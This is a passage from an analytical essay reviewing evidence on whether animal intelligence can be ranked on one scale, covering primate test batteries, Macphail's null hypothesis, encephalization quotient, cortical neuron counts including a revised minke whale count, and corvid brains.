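Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of published experiments on nonhuman primates to compare genera, which are groups of closely related species such as the macaques. Their data cover 24 genera and 30 procedures, grouped into nine kinds of problem. The problems include working a piece of food off a bent wire, choosing one of several crossed strings to pull, picking the odd one out of three objects, and remembering a hiding place after a delay.

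The team pooled studies only when their procedures were nearly identical. They left out infants and animals reared in isolation. They also left out tasks without a reward, because an animal that expects no reward may not try. Then they ranked the genera within each procedure. For example, seven members of the chimpanzee genus did better than 16 macaques on 40 bent-wire problems, so the chimpanzee genus ranks first on that procedure.

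Their statistical model treats the performance of genus i in procedure j as a sum of three parts:

Z(i, j) = θ(i) + η(i, kind of problem) + ε(i, j)

Here θ is the general ability of the genus, η is an extra strength or weakness on one kind of problem, and ε is error. For example, η would be large if macaques were good at every string problem and bad at every memory problem. If ability were a set of separate skills, many values of η would be large. Deaner and colleagues found no statistically significant values of η, and η varied less than one seventh as much as ε.

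They then dropped η and gave each genus a single score. These scores correctly ordered the two genera in 194 of 229 comparisons (84.7%), and restoring η did not raise that number. Great apes scored clearly higher than every other group. Old World monkeys (those of Africa and Asia) scored higher than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs.

Amici and colleagues cite this result as a single factor that explains about 85% of the variance. The figure is actually the percentage of comparisons that the scores predicted correctly, and coin tosses would get half of those right. It is also somewhat inflated, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the scores from the same rankings they then used the scores to predict.

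The data also have many gaps. One genus of monkeys appears in only one of the 30 procedures, and in one of the memory experiments, a single orangutan, a single gorilla and a single chimpanzee each represented a whole genus. With data this sparse, a special talent for one kind of problem would be hard to detect. All the tasks were nonsocial, and the team used only procedures on which some genera had done better than others. The data consist of rankings, which don't measure the distances between genera, so the unit of θ comes from an assumption that abilities follow a bell curve. Deaner and colleagues call the ranking of animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence flawed, and argue for the narrower claim that some primates do better across a wide variety of problems.

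In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland used reports of behaviour instead of test scores. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at concealed food, such as a nut in its shell). They also added published data on tactical deception. Because scientists write much more about some species than others, the team adjusted the counts for the number of publications on each species. They also removed most cases that would have been counted twice, such as innovative tool use.

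Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five behaviours were positive. They ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.6, whereas Poirier and colleagues found an average of 0.185 between tasks within species. Some of this difference is expected, because adding up many reports cancels noise that weakens correlations between individuals. The first component explained over 65% of the variance, compared with the 20% it would explain if the five measures were unrelated.

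Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so the 62 species are not independent pieces of evidence. Reader and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree. Branches that gained in tool use also tended to gain in innovation, although the first component's share of the variance fell to 53%.

The resulting ranking is loose. On a scale where the average primate scores about 0, apes average 1.55, Old World monkeys −0.02, the monkeys of the Americas −0.26 and prosimians −0.48, and the last three groups do not differ significantly. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins. Capuchins are American monkeys and are less closely related to humans than baboons are, so how closely a monkey is related to humans is a poor guide to its rank. The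 scores partly agree with the laboratory results, sharing 36% of their variance with an overall measure that Deaner's team had compiled from experiments.

Much of the evidence comes from a few kinds of animal. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded tool use in an earlier version of the same collection. Tool use is also the behaviour most closely tied to the common factor. Reader and colleagues got equivalent results without the great apes, but their data still included the capuchins. A monkey with nimble hands and hard-shelled food has more occasion than others to use tools, extract food and invent new methods, and the three counts could rise together for that reason alone. Reader and colleagues accept that their data can't rule out distinct skills that evolved together, and that they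 have no measure of spatial ability. They suspect that primates have both shared general processes and special adaptations.

*Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) uses largely the same data, extended to 69 species. Its common factor, called G, explains 61.7% of the variance. The analysis keeps cases that count towards two behaviours at once, which tends to raise the correlations. The main result is a correlation of 0.985 between how strongly a behaviour loads on G and how far apart species are on that behaviour. Tool use has the highest loading (0.905) and the largest average distance between species (0.925), while tactical deception has the lowest loading (0.688) and the smallest average distance (0.403).

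The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on five behaviours and the method almost guarantees it. For each of the 2,346 pairs of species, Fernandes and colleagues subtracted the score of the species with the lower G from that of the species with the higher G. The average difference must be larger for behaviours that follow G more closely. If we multiply each behaviour's loading by the standard deviation of its scores, we get within 10% of all five of their distances. The behaviours with high loadings do vary more between species, but that could be because observers report them more often, which lets the counts vary more and makes them more reliable. The paper presents its hypothesis as an extension of disputed claims about differences between human populations, but counts of primate behaviour have no bearing on those claims.

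### Evidence for separate skills

Counts and rankings that combine different studies also mix different methods, so an ape's advantage may reflect better training or an easier procedure. The Primate Cognition Test Battery mostly avoids this problem. If general ability rose steadily from lemurs to monkeys to apes, apes should score highest on all or nearly all of its six groups of tasks.

Schmitt and colleagues compared long-tailed macaques and baboons with the chimpanzees and orangutans that Herrmann and colleagues had tested. Chimpanzees beat macaques on space and causality, and beat baboons on causality alone. The difference on causality disappeared without one task, in which the animal had to rake in food with a stick. No monkey managed it. Long-tailed macaques crack open oysters with stones in the wild, so the task may have tested delicate handling more than causal understanding. There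 were no significant differences on quantities, social learning or communication. The macaques did better than both apes on theory of mind.

Fichtel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a comparison that included lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are. The smallest species they tested, the grey mouse lemur, has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees did better than all three lemur species on the physical tasks as a whole. Their advantage was clearest on the spatial tasks, where they beat every species except baboons. Baboons also beat all the lemurs on those tasks. On the social tasks as a whole, the seven species did not differ significantly, and chimpanzees did worse than ring-tailed lemurs on theory of mind.

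Ring-tailed lemurs outscored chimpanzees on understanding minds because of the intentions task, which an animal can solve by going to the cup where the researcher's hand has been. The lemurs looked up no more often when the researcher did than when the researcher did not, and Fichtel and colleagues do not conclude that lemurs understand minds better than chimpanzees do. The monkeys and lemurs did badly on the tasks that required skilled hands, but those scores may be a poor measure of their understanding. An easy task, such as choosing the larger amount, may not show which animals are better, because weaker ones also do well. Guessing also succeeds often when one cup in two or three holds food. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine options than on one with two, perhaps because they had more to lose from a wrong choice. The battery may therefore miss real differences,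 and finding no significant difference among small groups is weak evidence that the species are equal.

Amici and colleagues have better evidence for separate skills, because the ranking of species changed between tasks that did show differences among them. Their 17 tasks cover four abilities: holding back an impulsive response, remembering where food is, tracking cups as they swap, and choosing the cloth or string that supports the food. Spider monkeys were best at choosing the right support, ahead of all four great apes. Orangutans were especially good at holding back impulsive responses. Compared with the monkeys, chimpanzees and bonobos did better at tracking cups than their results on other tasks would predict.

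Their model resembles that of Deaner and colleagues, with one part for a species' overall ability and another for its extra strength in each kind of task. Each part accounted for 17% of the variance, and the other 66% was error. When the team analysed rankings of species averages, which contain less noise, overall ability accounted for 24% and specific strengths for 32%. So overall ability explained about 40% to 50% of the consistent variation between species. One weakness is that different people had tested different species. To check whether this affected the results, the team analysed only the three monkey species, which the same person had tested, and specific strengths still accounted for 13%.

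The conflict with Deaner and colleagues is partly about which tasks to include. Their nine kinds of problem included tool use and learning a long series of object choices, at which great apes excel, but almost nothing on holding back an impulse. Amici and colleagues also deliberately chose simple tasks, because a complicated task draws on several skills at once. If apes have one outstanding skill that many complicated tasks require, they will do best on most of them and appear better at everything. A single clear reversal between two species shows that they differ in some specific skill, so it is more useful to ask how much of the variation a general factor explains. Estimates so far range from about half to nearly all of it, depending on the tasks.

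### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrate species other than humans do not differ in intelligence. He called this the null hypothesis. He denied both qualitative differences, where one species has a mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative differences, where both species have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. One critic described the idea as an epitaph for the whole field.

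His argument depends on contextual variables, such as hunger or eyesight, that could explain why a fish fails at something a rat can do. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviewed later research and found that several supposed limits of pigeons disappeared when researchers changed the test.

In matching experiments, a pigeon sees a sample picture and earns food by pecking whichever of two other pictures matches it. Researchers then switch to new pictures to test whether the bird has learned to match or has only memorised the displays. Most early pigeons failed this test or gave doubtful results, while monkeys and chimpanzees passed. Researchers later varied how many times a pigeon had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new pictures, but those that pecked it 10 or 20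 times succeeded. Another team's pigeons failed even with 20 pecks, until the team trained them on three pictures instead of two. Two pictures make only 4 different displays, which a pigeon can memorise, whereas three make 12. With 20 pecks and three training pictures, pigeons did as well on new pictures as monkeys had.

Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to touch five pictures in a fixed order. When researchers showed them only two of the pictures, monkeys touched them in the right order, but pigeons performed at chance on pairs from the middle of the list. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change from whole lists to pairs had disrupted the birds' performance. They trained four pigeons on a list of four pictures and mixed just 16 middle pairs into the usual trials, and all four birds did well on the pairs.

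Equal scores on a test don't prove that two species have equal cognitive abilities. In another test, animals learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then see B and D together for the first time. Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons tend to choose B, as if they had worked out the whole order. But suppose an animal is equally likely to treat the new pair as BC, as CD or as a pair it knows nothing about. It picks B if it treats the pair as BC, picks B to avoid D if it treats the pair as CD, and otherwise guesses. It will then choose B 83% of the time (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6), which is close to what many animals score. Colombo and Scarf favour simple explanations of this kind for monkeys as well as for birds.

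Colombo and Scarf accept the null hypothesis's claim that species don't differ qualitatively, but they think species do differ quantitatively, mainly in how carefully a researcher has to arrange the conditions before the animal succeeds. Monkeys learn the matching rule with two training pictures and one response to the sample, while pigeons need three pictures and 20 pecks. Monkeys rank above pigeons on matching because they succeed under a wider range of conditions, but that order need not hold for other skills. Colombo and Scarf consider scrub jays the most convincing case of an animal that remembers what happened, where and when, with apes falling just short.

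The null hypothesis is hard to refute, as Macphail himself acknowledged, because there is no complete list of contextual variables. After any failure, a defender can say that the right conditions have not been found yet. Colombo and Scarf reply that some excuses are more plausible than others. For example, a screen that the animal cannot see properly is a much more serious problem than a slight change in the size of the pictures. Deaner and colleagues respond by comparing the same animals on many unrelated problems. Hunger or poor eyesight might explain a macaque's failure with bent wires, but that explanation becomes less likely when macaques also do worse than chimpanzees at sorting objects and remembering rooms.

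### How far the order reaches

The evidence supports a rough ranking of primates. Great apes do better on average than other primates at nonsocial problems, both in laboratory rankings and in counts of behaviour. The order below the apes is much less certain. Baboons, macaques and capuchins overlap, and prosimians rank below monkeys in the laboratory but do not score significantly lower in the counts. Great apes are also not better than monkeys at every relevant skill, as spider monkeys' performance with cloths and strings shows. Premise 1 is therefore a fair approximation for some comparisons, such as chimpanzees with lemurs on tracking hidden objects, but a poor one for others.

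None of this work measures the distances that premise 2 requires. The studies also left humans out of their scales, so even a perfect measure of G for the other primates would not give the distance between a chimpanzee and a human.

The ranking becomes less reliable as the animals become less alike. Deaner and colleagues chose primates because most of them rely on sight and have good control of their hands, so one procedure can suit nearly all of them. A monkey and a parrot are too different for one procedure to suit both. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given the full Primate Cognition Test Battery to four species of parrot. Fichtel and colleagues report that the parrots failed the tasks, and suggest that they may have been guessing or had anatomy unsuited to the tasks. Ravens, however, did about as well as great apes on a version of the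 same battery. A ranking of birds against apes would therefore depend heavily on which birds a researcher tested.

Some abilities may hardly differ across such distances. Broom (2025), in *One Biology and the Status of Humans*, cites a review by Lind and colleagues of experiments in which mammals, birds and bees had to remember a sample for a while before choosing its match. The reviewers found no evidence that memory lasts longer in monkeys and apes than in the other animals. Honeybees have also learned the matching rule and carried it over from one sense to another. Colombo and Scarf note that nobody has shown this transfer in a nonhuman primate. This does not make a bee more intelligent than a macaque, but a scale that includes both animals has to give the skill some weight, and the tests do not determine how much.

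## Brain size and neuron counts as measures of intelligence

A measure of intelligence that does not depend on the choice of tests would be useful. Brain weight is easy to measure and does not depend on whether the animal was hungry or could lift the cup. According to *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner et al., 2000), rankings of species by behaviour were so contentious that researchers turned to anatomy and assumed that ability corresponds to the size of the brain or of certain parts of it. People who study fossils have even less choice, because a skull can show roughly how big a brain was but not how many neurons it held.

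Premise 2 has so far lacked a unit, and a measurable property of the brain might provide one. If ability rose in step with such a property, we could compare the gap in ability between a macaque and a chimpanzee with the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. The main candidates are brain mass relative to body mass, brain mass on its own, and the number of neurons.

### Brain mass relative to body mass

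Raw brain mass is a problematic measure of intelligence because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, but dividing it by body mass ranks small animals highest. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* gives a mouse's brain mass as 0.6 g and its body mass as 20 g, a ratio of 3%. A human brain is about 2% of body mass.

The encephalization quotient is meant to avoid both problems. The psychologist Harry Jerison gave its formula in 1973:

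EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams, and the expression in brackets is the brain mass expected of a typical mammal of that size. Surface area grows with volume to the power of 2/3, and the formula uses the same exponent, so an animal with eight times the mass needs only four times the brain mass to get the same EQ. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* explains EQ on the grounds that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain tissue for jobs such as regulating temperature, and any beyond that is spare capacity for processing information.

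Here are the sums for a person of 70 kg, a capuchin of 3 kg and a gorilla of 160 kg:

- Human: 1,460 / (0.12 × 70,000^(2/3)) = 1,460 / 204 = 7.2
- Capuchin: 70 / (0.12 × 3,000^(2/3)) = 70 / 25 = 2.8
- Gorilla: 574 / (0.12 × 160,000^(2/3)) = 574 / 354 = 1.6

The human and gorilla brain masses come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The other masses are round figures for adults. The results agree well with *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization*, which lists 7.3–7.7 for humans, 1.4–1.7 for gorillas and 2.2–2.5 for chimpanzees.

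Humans have the highest EQ by a wide margin. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, EQ has been the standard proxy for cognitive ability since Jerison because it singles out humans. That is a weak reason to trust it, since researchers already believed that humans were the most intelligent species. EQ has to get some other comparison right before we can learn anything new from it.

A person's EQ also changes with their weight. If the person in the example gains 30 kg, their EQ falls from 7.2 to 5.6, even though their intelligence hasn't changed. EQ also depends on which mammals are used to work out the expected brain mass, and the anthropologist Schoenemann gives a range of 5 to 7 for humans for this reason alone. He adds that EQ is easy to calculate, but that it is "completely unclear" what differences in it mean for behaviour.

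### Capuchins and gorillas

A capuchin's EQ is nearly twice a gorilla's, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) cites this pair as a counterexample to the supposed link between EQ and ability. Capuchins also have a higher EQ than chimpanzees. This undermines Scott Alexander's use of EQ to measure the distance from chimpanzees to humans, because the same scale would place capuchins between them.

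The problem is mostly the exponent. The gorilla in the example weighs 53 times as much as the capuchin, and its brain is 8.2 times as heavy. With an exponent of 2/3, its brain should be 14 times as heavy, so the gorilla seems to fall short. But a big body may not need that much extra brain. *A farewell to the encephalization quotient*, a 2021 paper by Carel van Schaik and three co-authors, estimated the exponent by comparing adult males and females of primate species in which males are much larger. Since the two sexes belong to one species, the difference between their brains should mainly reflect the difference between their bodies. The best estimate was about 0.27. With that exponent, the gorilla would need a brain only 2.9 times as heavy as the capuchin's, far less than it has. The gorilla ranks above the capuchin if the exponent is below about 0.53, and below it if the exponent is higher.

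Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, goes further and argues that no exponent is right for all mammals, because brain mass rises with body mass at a different rate in each group. If one line is fitted to monkeys, apes and insect-eaters such as shrews, the monkeys and apes with the largest brains fall below it and the insect-eaters with the smallest brains fall above it. On this view, mammals as a whole have no single expected brain mass for a given body mass. The proportions of the brain also differ between groups. Willemet found that, for a given size of medulla (at the base of the brain), the neocortex (the folded outer layer that handles perception, planning and much else) was on average twice as large in monkeys and apes as in carnivores.

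### Brain mass on its own

In 2007, Robert Deaner, Karin Isler, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general ability scores that Deaner and colleagues had given to primate genera. Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked, reported that overall brain size and overall neocortex size stood out as predictors, which surprised the researchers. EQ, which corrects for body size, was a poorer predictor. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain size predicts intelligence*, correcting for a species' body size may be a mistake.

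Willemet notes that body size predicted the scores even better than brain size did, although a heavier body presumably doesn't make an animal better at choosing the right string. Any trait that is large in great apes, which had the highest scores, and small in lemurs will predict the scores well. Body size, brain size and test scores probably all rise together across the primate family tree, which makes it hard to tell how much the brain contributes to the scores.

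A later test used much more uniform data, from a collaboration called ManyPrimates that had given 421 animals from 41 species the same memory task. Each animal saw food go under one of three cups and chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. ManyPrimates found that none of 11 features of a species' way of life, such as group size, home range or the share of fruit in its diet, predicted its score. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) then added brain measures to the analysis.

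Brain mass predicted scores, but EQ did not. Across all 41 species, the effect of brain mass was only just significant, and it was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. But many species had only one or two animals. When the team analyzed only the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the estimate barely changed but became much more certain. In those species, doubling brain mass went with an increase of about 8 percentage points in correct choices (the 95% interval is 5 to 10), a large effect on a task where guessing gets 33%. Still, 11 species is a small sample, and the near-perfect fit that van Schaik and colleagues report for them would probably weaken with more species.

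It is less clear what the large-brained animals were better at. They were already ahead at 0 seconds, and every species then forgot at about the same rate. If the advantage were better memory, all species should have done well with no delay, and the small-brained ones should have fallen behind as the delay grew. van Schaik and colleagues suggest that the large-brained animals may have paid closer attention to where the food went. Another possibility is that small-brained animals took longer to choose and so had to remember for longer than the measured delay. The neocortex and the cerebellum (a densely packed structure at the back of the brain) predicted scores no better than the brain as a whole in these 11 species, which the team takes as support for a general ability over a special memory skill. The whole-brain result is at least evidence against EQ, which had also failed in earlier comparisons,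 including a study of self-control in 36 species.

### The same brains, different conclusions

Many studies look at which species have evolved unusually large brains for their bodies to infer what large brains are for. Researchers have proposed social life, eating fruit and long childhoods as explanations.

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, showed how much the answer to what explains primate brain size depends on the analyst. They used data on 40 primate species to test six common explanations: the number of females in a group, the number of males, age at maturity, lifespan, rate of innovation and percentage of fruit in the diet. Including or excluding each explanation gives 2^6 − 1 = 63 statistical models, leaving out the empty one. They ran all 63 for both the whole brain and the neocortex, correcting for body mass every time. Each explanation appeared in 32 of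 the 63 models.

For the whole brain, fruit was significant in 26 of its 32 models and the number of females in only 4. For the neocortex, the number of females was always significant and fruit never was. Researchers studying the same animals could therefore report that diet drove brain evolution if they measured whole brains, or that social life did if they measured the neocortex. Innovation, the explanation closest to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, was not significant in any model of the whole brain or the neocortex. Every model corrected for body mass, so this result is consistent with the failure of EQ and is not evidence against absolute brain size as a measure of intelligence.

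Changing the data affected the results just as much. An earlier study had found that brain size was linked to eating fruit but not to group size. The link to fruit disappeared with updated figures for diet and other traits, and a link to group size appeared with a different set of brain measurements. Wartel and colleagues also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the claimed limit of about 150 people on the social group a human brain can support. With more data and a correction for shared ancestry, the number fell to 22, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.000001 to more than 309 million people.

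Part of the reason is that body size accounts for over 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Researchers who correct for body mass have to explain the remaining few percent using several traits that are correlated with each other, with data from a few dozen species. Comparing brain mass directly with test scores avoids some of these problems, but the samples are still small.

### Counting neurons

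Brain mass is at best an indirect measure of capacity to process information, because neurons do the signalling and two brains of the same mass can hold very different numbers of them. For most of the twentieth century, comparing neuron counts was slow because researchers had to count cells in thin slices under a microscope and scale up to the whole brain.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. The researcher grinds the tissue in detergent until the cells break open and only their nuclei remain whole, spread evenly through the liquid. A dye makes all the nuclei visible, and an antibody marks those from neurons. The researcher counts the nuclei in a few drops, works out what share came from neurons, and scales up to the full volume. A few drops can represent the whole because mixing removes the differences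 between parts of the brain.

Counts of this kind show that brain mass rises with neuron number at different rates in different groups of mammals. A primate cerebral cortex (the neocortex with some older neighbouring regions) with ten times as many neurons has about 12 times the mass. In other mammals, the same increase comes with about 38 times the mass, because the neurons get bigger and more spread out as their number rises. The exponents behind these figures, 1.09 and 1.58, and the masses and counts below come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The last column gives the ratio between mass and count.

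| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Cortical neurons per gram of brain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 11 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gorilla | 574 | 8–9 (estimate) | 14–16 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | 13–16 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |

A giraffe and a rhesus macaque have the same number of cortical neurons, though the giraffe's brain is more than seven times as heavy. When animals are ranked by cortical neuron count, the elephant no longer outranks humans, and the gorilla ranks well above the capuchin because both are primates and the gorilla's brain is much larger. Humans again rank first, this time without any special correction. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate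 brain in terms of neuron numbers.

The ranking depends on counting only the cortex. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain* gives whole-brain totals of 86 billion neurons in humans, 28 billion in chimpanzees, 33 billion in gorillas and 251 billion in elephants. About 97% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Most mammals have roughly four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues assume that the extra cerebellar neurons are used for sensing and movement, perhaps to control the trunk, and leave them out when discussing cognition.

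That is plausible, but it is an assumption. Magielse and colleagues review evidence that the human cerebellum is involved in working memory, decision-making and understanding other people. If the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons contribute to anything similar, counting only cortical neurons underrates elephants. Part of the appeal of the cortical count, as with EQ, is that it ranks humans first.

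### The minke whale

Whales used to be the most serious problem for the neuron hypothesis. Earlier counts put the minke whale at 12.8 billion cortical neurons, about as many as a human, and the pilot whale at over 37 billion, more than twice the human number. If those counts were right, either pilot whales were more intelligent than people or the number of cortical neurons was a poor guide to ability.

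Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues obtained the brain of one adult male minke whale during the Icelandic whaling season. They cut the right half of the cortex into 148 blocks, processed every block, and doubled the neuron count. This gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the older figure. It is close to the 3.4 billion they had predicted from the cortex's mass using the rule for mammals other than primates. The rule for primates would have given 35.9 billion.

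They attribute the older figure to thin sampling. The earlier team looked at 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one for each small window they examined. Other kinds of brain cell are far more common in a whale's cortex, so the same windows contained plenty of them. The two methods roughly agree on those cells, so it is unlikely that the new method lost most of the whale's cells. One whale is a very small sample, but individuals of a species typically vary by 20–50%, far too little to explain a fourfold difference.

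The neuron count puts the minke whale between monkeys and great apes. The researchers who made it expect similar abilities if everything else is equal, but they give reasons to doubt that it is. The whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, so each one probably combines less information. They all contain a protein that may help produce heat, which is useful in cold water but could leave less energy for signalling. The same number of neurons may therefore not indicate the same ability in a whale as in a monkey.

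### From neurons to ability

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron counts of dinosaurs from their skulls and suggested that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. The argument that followed is mostly about dinosaurs, but it depends on whether animals with similar numbers of neurons should have similar abilities. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (December 2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues say the link between neuron counts and ability is real but too noisy for such inferences. Jensen and colleagues call forebrain neuron counts the best available measure based on the brain. Both teams think the figures for extinct dinosaurs are too vague to reveal anything about how the animals thought.

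Caspar and colleagues point out that very few studies have compared measured neuron counts with behaviour. They examined 16 papers that Jensen and colleagues had cited for the link, and none used neuron counts directly. Most used brain size, often relative to body size. They also withdrew an argument from their own earlier paper, which had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater ability, because the minke whale count has made that claim doubtful.

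Their other main argument is that large animals tend to have more neurons, so a high count in a large dinosaur can be explained by its size rather than its intelligence. Body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among mammals, and about 90% among primates. Caspar and colleagues add that even humans have roughly the number that their body mass would predict. That match is loose, because these figures come from logarithmic graphs, on which a factor of two is a small step. A gorilla can weigh more than twice as much as a person and has about half as many cortical neurons. Body size explains most of the difference in neuron counts between a mouse and an elephant, but not the difference between a gorilla and a human.

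If extra neurons make an animal more able, individuals with more neurons should outperform others of their species. Caspar and colleagues describe the evidence as equivocal. Evidence from guppies bred in the laboratory for large brains supports the idea, but a study of laboratory mice does not. In people, estimates based on brain anatomy suggest a moderate effect that differs markedly between the sexes.

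There is much more human data on brain volume. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, cites a review of 88 studies in which brain volume and intelligence correlated at about 0.24, though most studies put the figure between 0.3 and 0.4. At these correlations, brain volume predicts between 6% and 16% of the variance in test scores. Cairó also gives Einstein's cranial capacity as 1,230 cubic centimetres, considerably less than the adult average. A single case is weak evidence, but brain size could not serve as the scale for the human end of Yudkowsky's diagram, which runs from a mouse to Einstein.

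A weak effect of brain size or neuron count on intelligence within a species does not rule out a strong one between species. People's brains vary modestly, and differences in health or schooling can easily hide the effect of a few percent more neurons. A chimpanzee, by contrast, has nearly four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus macaque. But no experiment can give a macaque as many neurons as a chimpanzee without changing anything else, so the argument that more neurons cause greater ability rests on comparisons between species that also differ in body size, lifespan and brain organization.

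### Turning a brain measure into a distance

Even if cortical neurons are the right thing to count, the counts don't show whether a chimpanzee is closer in ability to a human or to a macaque. A rhesus macaque has 1.7 billion, a chimpanzee about 6.5 billion and a human 16.3 billion. The chimpanzee is closer to the human by ratio, because it has 3.8 times as many neurons as the macaque and the human has only 2.5 times as many as the chimpanzee. But it is closer to the macaque by subtraction, since it has 4.8 billion more neurons than the macaque and 9.8 billion fewer than the human. Alexander met the same problem with EQ, and it also arises with brain mass. A more accurate count cannot fix this, because we lack a rule for how much ability each additional neuron adds.

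The closest thing to such a rule is a line fitted to test results, like the one van Schaik and colleagues drew for memory of hidden food. Extended to human brains, their line would give people about 97% correct, compared with 83% for chimpanzees. That 14-point gap is a reasonable guess at how much better people would do at finding a grape under a cup, but it doesn't measure the overall difference in ability between the two species. The same line would give a minke whale an impossible 104%. A fitted line describes one task over the range of brains used to fit it, and a harder task would produce a different slope.

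Brain measures can give some support for ranking primates by ability, and absolute brain size does this better than EQ. They cannot show whether having 2.5 times as many cortical neurons makes an animal slightly or vastly more able. Outside the primates, brain mass is a poor guide even to the ranking, since the ravens that matched great apes on the test battery have much lighter brains than macaques.

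## What corvids show about brains and ability

Corvids are the crow family, songbirds that also include ravens, jackdaws, magpies and jays. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020), the lines leading to birds and mammals split about 300 million years ago, five times as long ago as those leading to lemurs and monkeys. If ravens and chimpanzees share an ability that their last common ancestor lacked, it must have evolved twice, in brains with different structures. Corvids are therefore a good test of whether the brain measures that roughly rank primates by ability work for other animals.

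The evidence that corvids are clever was long mostly anecdotal. In *Why are ravens smart?* (2023), Bugnyar recalls that the biologist Bernd Heinrich searched the scientific literature and found more than 1,000 entries describing ravens as smart, all but one of them anecdotes. Most of the experiments date from the last three decades. Bugnyar attributes the birds' abilities to their social life. Young ravens spend years in loose foraging groups with a clear dominance order, and at one site in the Austrian Alps a raven may have to deal with the ranks of some 200 others. Bugnyar concedes that a raven might not remember all those ranks, because it could judge a stranger by its size or displays.

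### Many neurons in a small space

A raven's brain has a volume of about 14.5 cubic centimetres, less than a sixth of a rhesus macaque's. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 bird species with the isotropic fractionator, the same method that produced the mammal counts. Parrots and songbirds had, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives a range of 136 million to 2.17 billion neurons for songbirds and 227 million to 3.14 billion for parrots.

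Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, some corvids and parrots have as many neurons as some primates in the pallium, the forebrain region that contains the cerebral cortex in mammals. In *Bird brains*, Chappell (2016) suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly favoured small, tightly packed neurons.

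This explains much of how a bird could rival a monkey, but it does not put a raven level with a chimpanzee. The songbird with the most neurons has 2.17 billion in its whole brain. Even if all of them were in its pallium, that would be only about a third of the 6–7 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex.

A bird's neuron may also do a different amount of work from a mammal's. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of a mammal's cortex, and argues that birds would need more neurons to do the same computations. Chappell argues, in birds' favour, that neurons that sit close together may exchange signals faster. Gogola and colleagues describe a bird pallium with neurons in dense clusters rather than the layers of the mammalian cortex, although its sensory areas also have some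 layers and columns. Nobody has worked out how many crow neurons do the work of one monkey neuron, so we can't predict how able a crow should be from neuron counts alone.

### The transparent cylinder

One simple test has played a large part in the argument about brains. The animal first learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by going in at either end. The researcher then swaps in a transparent tube of the same size, so the animal can see the food straight ahead. It passes a trial if it still goes round to an end and fails if it bumps into the front. The psychologist Adele Diamond used the task to study how human babies and infant rhesus monkeys learn to hold back a movement. Babies between 6 and 12 months old struggle to retrieve objects from behind transparent barriers.

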